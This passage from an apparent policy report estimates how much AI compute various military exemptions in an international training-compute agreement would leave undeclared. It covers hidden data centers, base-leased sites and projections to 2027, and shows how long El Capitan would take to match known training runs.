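All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that concealing 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but that no one could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Baker and colleagues treat searching for hidden data centers as a separate task from checking declared ones. Most of the tools they consider ready for it involve people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. They say it is unclear how well these work. The search gets easier if inspectors track new chips from the factory, because they then need to look only for chips made before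 the agreement began.

A military exemption would make this search less useful, because an unregistered cluster in a satellite picture would not necessarily be a violation. It could be a lawful military site, and its owner could say so without proving it. Inspectors could still count such sites, but they couldn't tell a legal one from an illegal one unless the state had declared at least its exempt total.

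### The share under each kind of exemption

| What the exemption covers | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that the government owns | 66,000 (0.3%) | 131,000 (0.7%) | 356,000 (1.8%) |
| Owned machines and halls set aside for classified work | 72,000 (0.4%) | 170,000 (0.9%) | 494,000 (2.5%) |
| All compute, in so far as its use is for defense | 78,000 (0.4%) | 190,000 (1.0%) | 554,000 (2.8%) |
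| The same owned machines and halls, plus reclassified commercial sites | 72,000 (0.4%) | 563,000 (2.8%) | 1,090,000 (5.5%) |
| Any site with some defense use | No estimate | No estimate | Up to 11.9 million (60%) |

An exemption based on who owns the compute would leave the least undeclared. The first row counts all of China's estimated holdings as owned, because the only rental contracts on record there are small. It excludes the US Energy Department's civil laboratories. If the exemption covered the whole department, Lux would add 10,000 H100e, and the older machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne would probably add tens of thousands more. Together, they could raise the middle figure by half.

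The third row adds shared compute, for which there is very little evidence. The Defense Department's GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users, according to KXXV's *Military use and development of data centers*. US Central Command ran its chatbot for 900 people on four H100s. At the same ratio, GenAI.mil would need

1,300,000 ÷ 900 × 4 ≈ 5,800 H100s.

Many of those users probably open it only now and then, though some may run heavy jobs. The low column adds 6,000 H100e for this, the middle 20,000 for all countries together, and the high 60,000. Even at ten times the American figure, shared use adds only 0.3 percent of the world stock, provided that the exemption covers only the military's part of a site.

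The last row shows how much compute could go undeclared if the exemption covered any data center with a military customer. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle all sell cloud services to defense ministries, and together they owned about 11.9 million H100e at the end of 2025. The true figure is lower because many of their data centers surely have no military customer, but nobody outside the companies knows which ones do.

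An exemption for compute on military bases would have covered little besides the armed forces' own machines in 2025, but it could cover much more once companies start building data centers on land they lease from the Army. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that the companies expect to invest billions of dollars in each of the projects at Fort Bliss and Dugway. A first phase of $5 billion would hold 100,000 to 170,000 H100e, at $30,000 to $50,000 per H100e.

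The full Fort Bliss site could be several times that size. XYZ.pl's *Pentagon chce centrów danych dla AI. Kongres chce kontroli* cites local reports that the site may need more energy than about 460,000 utility customers use. If each customer used as much as an average American home, about 1.2 kilowatts, together they would use roughly 550 megawatts. That would run 340,000 H100e with an allowance for cooling, or 480,000 without one. Both figures are below the 540,000 estimated from the land area. Utility customers include businesses, which use more than homes, so the real demand may be higher.

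KXXV reports that 207 acres are on offer at Fort Hood, which would hold about 81,000 H100e at the density of Amazon's Indiana campus. Adding Fort Bliss and Dugway would bring the total to nearly 1.1 million H100e on three bases. The developers plan to sell any compute the Army doesn't use, so a base-wide exemption would mostly hide commercial compute.

### Why less than one percent can still matter

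El Capitan has 0.2 percent of the world stock, yet it could repeat some famous training runs. If it reached 40 percent of its 16-bit peak, it would perform

44,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 1.76 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second.

GPT-4's training run is usually estimated at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would take about 13 days. A run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the estimated size of Grok 4's, would take about 330 days.

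Whether an exemption could defeat an agreement depends on those times. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. El Capitan could reach 10<sup>25</sup> in about a week but would need nearly two years to reach 10<sup>27</sup>. The draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues also bans further training of a finished model beyond 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which El Capitan could reach in about an hour and a half.

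In practice, the machine would probably take longer. Its builders designed it for physics simulations, and a training run also needs software and a network that keep tens of thousands of chips synchronized. If utilization fell to 20 percent, the two runs would take 26 days and almost two years, respectively.

The laboratory would also have to put its weapons work aside. Even at 40 percent utilization, a training run given a third of the machine's time would take 39 days at GPT-4's scale and 2.7 years at Grok 4's. A weapons laboratory might accept a few weeks' delay to its other work in a crisis, but none would want to lose its main computer for a year.

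Few people have experience with very large training runs, and they are expensive to hire. Epoch AI mentions the enormous pay packages that Meta offered top researchers in 2025, which a government laboratory could hardly match. The laboratory would also need trillions of words of cleaned text, and the examples and human feedback that turn a raw model into a useful one. A state could get some of this from companies, but that would involve many more people who might reveal a secret project.

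Starting from a published model avoids most of these problems. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model fits on two of El Capitan's four-chip nodes, so the machine could run about 5,500 copies. It could also adapt such a model to military work with far less compute than training one from scratch. Koopmanschap and Barten add that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. A machine that is harmless when an agreement sets its first threshold may therefore become dangerous later, even with the same chips.

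The holdings at the end of 2025, though, were too small for the frontier itself. In the middle column, the US government owned or had reserved a total of 87,000 H100e, divided among several agencies and security levels, and China's forces had 50,000. So probably no military or intelligence agency had a single cluster of 100,000 H100e. China could have had one only if the high estimate is roughly correct.

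### The share at the end of 2027

AI Arsenal would buy 590,000 to 980,000 H100e at 2026 costs. AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, if the department made all its purchases 18 months later, it would get about 1.5 times as many, or 0.9 to 1.5 million. That would be 4 to 7 percent of the world stock at the end of 2025, but only 1.1 to 1.8 percent if the stock doubled twice, to 80 million H100e.

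Two doublings is probably too slow. The stock tripled in 2025 alone, and Epoch AI's estimate for quarterly sales, 4 million H100e at the end of 2025 and growing 2.5-fold a year, leads to

20 million + 29 million sold in 2026 + 73 million sold in 2027 ≈ 120 million H100e.

Epoch AI warns that spending may not keep growing rapidly after 2026. If sales stayed at 10 million H100e a quarter from the end of 2026, the stock would still reach about 90 million H100e.

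| Military compute at the end of 2027 | H100e | Share of 90 million | Share of 120 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress provides no new money | 470,000 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| AI Arsenal and the $9 billion intelligence request fully built | 2.3 million | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| The same, with half of Amazon's government expansion classified | 2.9 million | 3.2% | 2.4% |

The first row adds the high figures for the emergency $800 million, for the Mission and Vision supercomputers, and for a tenth of Amazon's expansion to the middle estimate for the United States. It also includes twice the current holdings of China and the other states. If those holdings grew sixfold instead, as the world stock would, the total would rise by about 330,000 H100e, or 0.3 percent of the larger world stock. The second and third rows may count some chips twice, since the intelligence request could pay for part of Amazon's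 buildings.

The first row is by far the most likely, and fully building both programs by December 2027 is close to impossible. Banner and Backbone reports that Adam Smith, the Democrat expected to lead the House Armed Services Committee from January, wants to hold total defense spending for fiscal 2027 to $1 trillion. The administration had asked for about $1.5 trillion, including the money for AI Arsenal. The intelligence request may have a better chance of approval, but The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that even if it were approved immediately, the agencies would face a significant delay while Amazon and other providers built suitable data centers.

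Military compute would have to exceed 12 million H100e to pass 10 percent of a 120-million stock. The largest total in the table is 2.9 million, about a quarter of that. Buying another 9 million at the AI Arsenal's lowest price, about $20,000 per H100e, would cost roughly $180 billion, as much as six more programs the size of the AI Arsenal. A collapse in commercial demand wouldn't push the military share above 10 percent either. For 2.9 million to exceed that share, the world stock would have to be below 29 million, and buyers had already taken 31 million by mid-2026.

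A broad exemption could leave more than 10 percent of compute undeclared much more easily. It would have to cover only eight or nine commercial sites of 1.4 million H100e each, in addition to the 470,000 H100e in the table's first row. According to Epoch AI, xAI is aiming for that size at Colossus 2 in 2026. A clause that exempted every data center with a military customer could also push the share past 10 percent. The share also looks larger if the declarations cover only large, well-known sites. A single exempt site the size of Colossus 1 would be 10 percent of the 3 million H100e that Epoch AI had located.

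AI Arsenal would change the number of frontier-scale military clusters much more than the share of compute left undeclared. If 1.5 million H100e were spread evenly over six sites, each site would have 250,000 and could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months. But if the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, those of mid-2027 will be about 25 times as big as Grok 4's, and all six sites working together would then need about eight months for one.
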